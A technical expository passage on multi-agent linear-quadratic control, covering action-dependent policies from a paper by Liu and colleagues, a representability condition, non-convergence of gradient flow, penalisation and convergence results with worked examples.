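Some of the difficulties disappear in linear-quadratic control, where actions are continuous. The state is a vector $x$ that the agents want to keep near zero without using large actions $u$. It evolves as $x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t)$, and the team minimises the expected sum of $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$ over time. The best central controller is linear, $u=-Kx$.

The cost is not convex in $K$, but it satisfies gradient domination, so gradient methods find the optimum from any controller that keeps the system stable. If every agent sees the full state, this guarantee extends to independent learners. Each agent owns some rows of $K$, and the team's gradient is the agents' gradients stacked. When no agent can improve by a small change, the whole gradient is zero and $K$ is globally optimal. The agents here have exactly the same parameters as the central controller, whereas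 in the game with A and B, the probability of a joint action was the product of the agents' probabilities, which created the trap.

This changes when agents see only parts of the state, because many entries of $K$ must then be zero. Finding the best such controller is NP-hard in general. Liu and colleagues, in *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation*, let agents also see some of the others' actions:

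$$u=-Kx+Lu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=-(I-L)^{-1}Kx.$$

The matrix $L$ follows an action dependency graph, so the agents can choose in order. Suppose agent 1 sees only $x_1$ and plays $u_1=-k_1x_1$. Agent 2 sees $x_2$ and $u_1$, and plays

$$u_2=-k_2x_2+\ell u_1=-k_2x_2-\ell k_1x_1.$$

Agent 1's action reveals $x_1$, so agent 2 now responds to $x_1$ without seeing it directly. The benefit comes from this information, as it did when mechanic 2 could see where mechanic 1 went.

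Liu and colleagues give an exact condition for when such controllers can represent almost every central controller. Let each of $N$ agents have a state of $n$ numbers and an action of $m$ numbers. Every agent must then satisfy

$$m\times(\text{actions it sees})+n\times(\text{states it sees, including its own})\ge nN.$$

Each agent needs at least as many numbers as the full state contains. Seeing actions can replace seeing states, but doesn't reduce the total information required. The first agent in the order sees no actions, so it must see the whole state.

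### A controller that gradient flow can never reach

The larger set of controllers leaves out some controllers that it can approximate arbitrarily well. In the two-agent example, agent 2's response to $x_1$ is $c=\ell k_1$. If agent 1 does nothing, then $k_1=0$, so agent 2 learns nothing about $x_1$ from agent 1's action and $c$ must be zero. Liu and colleagues choose a system whose best controller would have $k_1=0$ and $c\approx0.288$. The agents can never reach this controller, but they can get as close as they like by making $k_1$ tiny and $\ell$ large enough to keep $c$ near 0.288.

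Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, therefore never converges in this system. The cost approaches 0.240 while $\ell$ grows without bound. With a central controller, the cost is coercive, meaning that it goes to infinity if the parameters do, and this keeps gradient flow within a bounded region. The cost is no longer coercive when agents see others' actions.

The policies found along the way are still useful. The best controller without action dependencies has a cost of 0.381. Liu and colleagues started from that controller, stopped once the gradient was small, and reached a cost of 0.242, with $k_1=0.012$ and $\ell=22.8$. A central controller would have a cost of about 0.23. The model assumes that agent 2 reads agent 1's action without error, and the learned controller looks fragile because it would multiply any such error by nearly 23.

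Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert L\rVert^2$ makes the cost coercive again. Gradient flow then always converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but that point may not be the best one. With $\lambda=0.001$, the best penalised controller in the example has $\ell\approx3.6$ and a cost of about 0.268, excluding the penalty. A smaller $\lambda$ brings this cost closer to 0.240. Liu and colleagues state that the gap, including the penalty, shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$. That cannot be true here, because the penalty alone is $\lambda\ell^2/2$ and $\ell$ must grow without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

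### Local and global convergence

Gradient flow converges to an optimal controller even without the penalty if it starts close enough, the agents can represent the optimal central controller, and some technical conditions hold. Its distance to the set of optimal controllers then shrinks exponentially.

Liu and colleagues compared controllers from the same starting point in a simulation with six agents. Without action dependencies, the cost settled at 130.1, 41% above the central optimum of 92.0. With six of the 15 possible dependencies and a vanishing penalty, it fell to 99.1. With 14 dependencies, the condition for representing the central controller held and the team reached the optimum.

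Gradient flow that starts further from the optimum may never reach it. Take two subsystems, $x_1(t+1)=2x_1(t)+u_1(t)$ and $x_2(t+1)=u_2(t)$. Agent 1 sees both states and plays $u_1=-k_{11}x_1-k_{12}x_2$, while agent 2 sees $x_2$ and $u_1$. If $k_{11}=0$, the system is unstable whatever the other parameters are. Stable controllers exist with $k_{11}$ on either side of zero, but gradient flow cannot cross between them because the cost goes to infinity at the edge of stability. When $Q$ and $R$ are identity matrices, the optimum has $k_{11}\approx1.62$, so a team that starts with a negative $k_{11}$ never reaches it, with or without the penalty.
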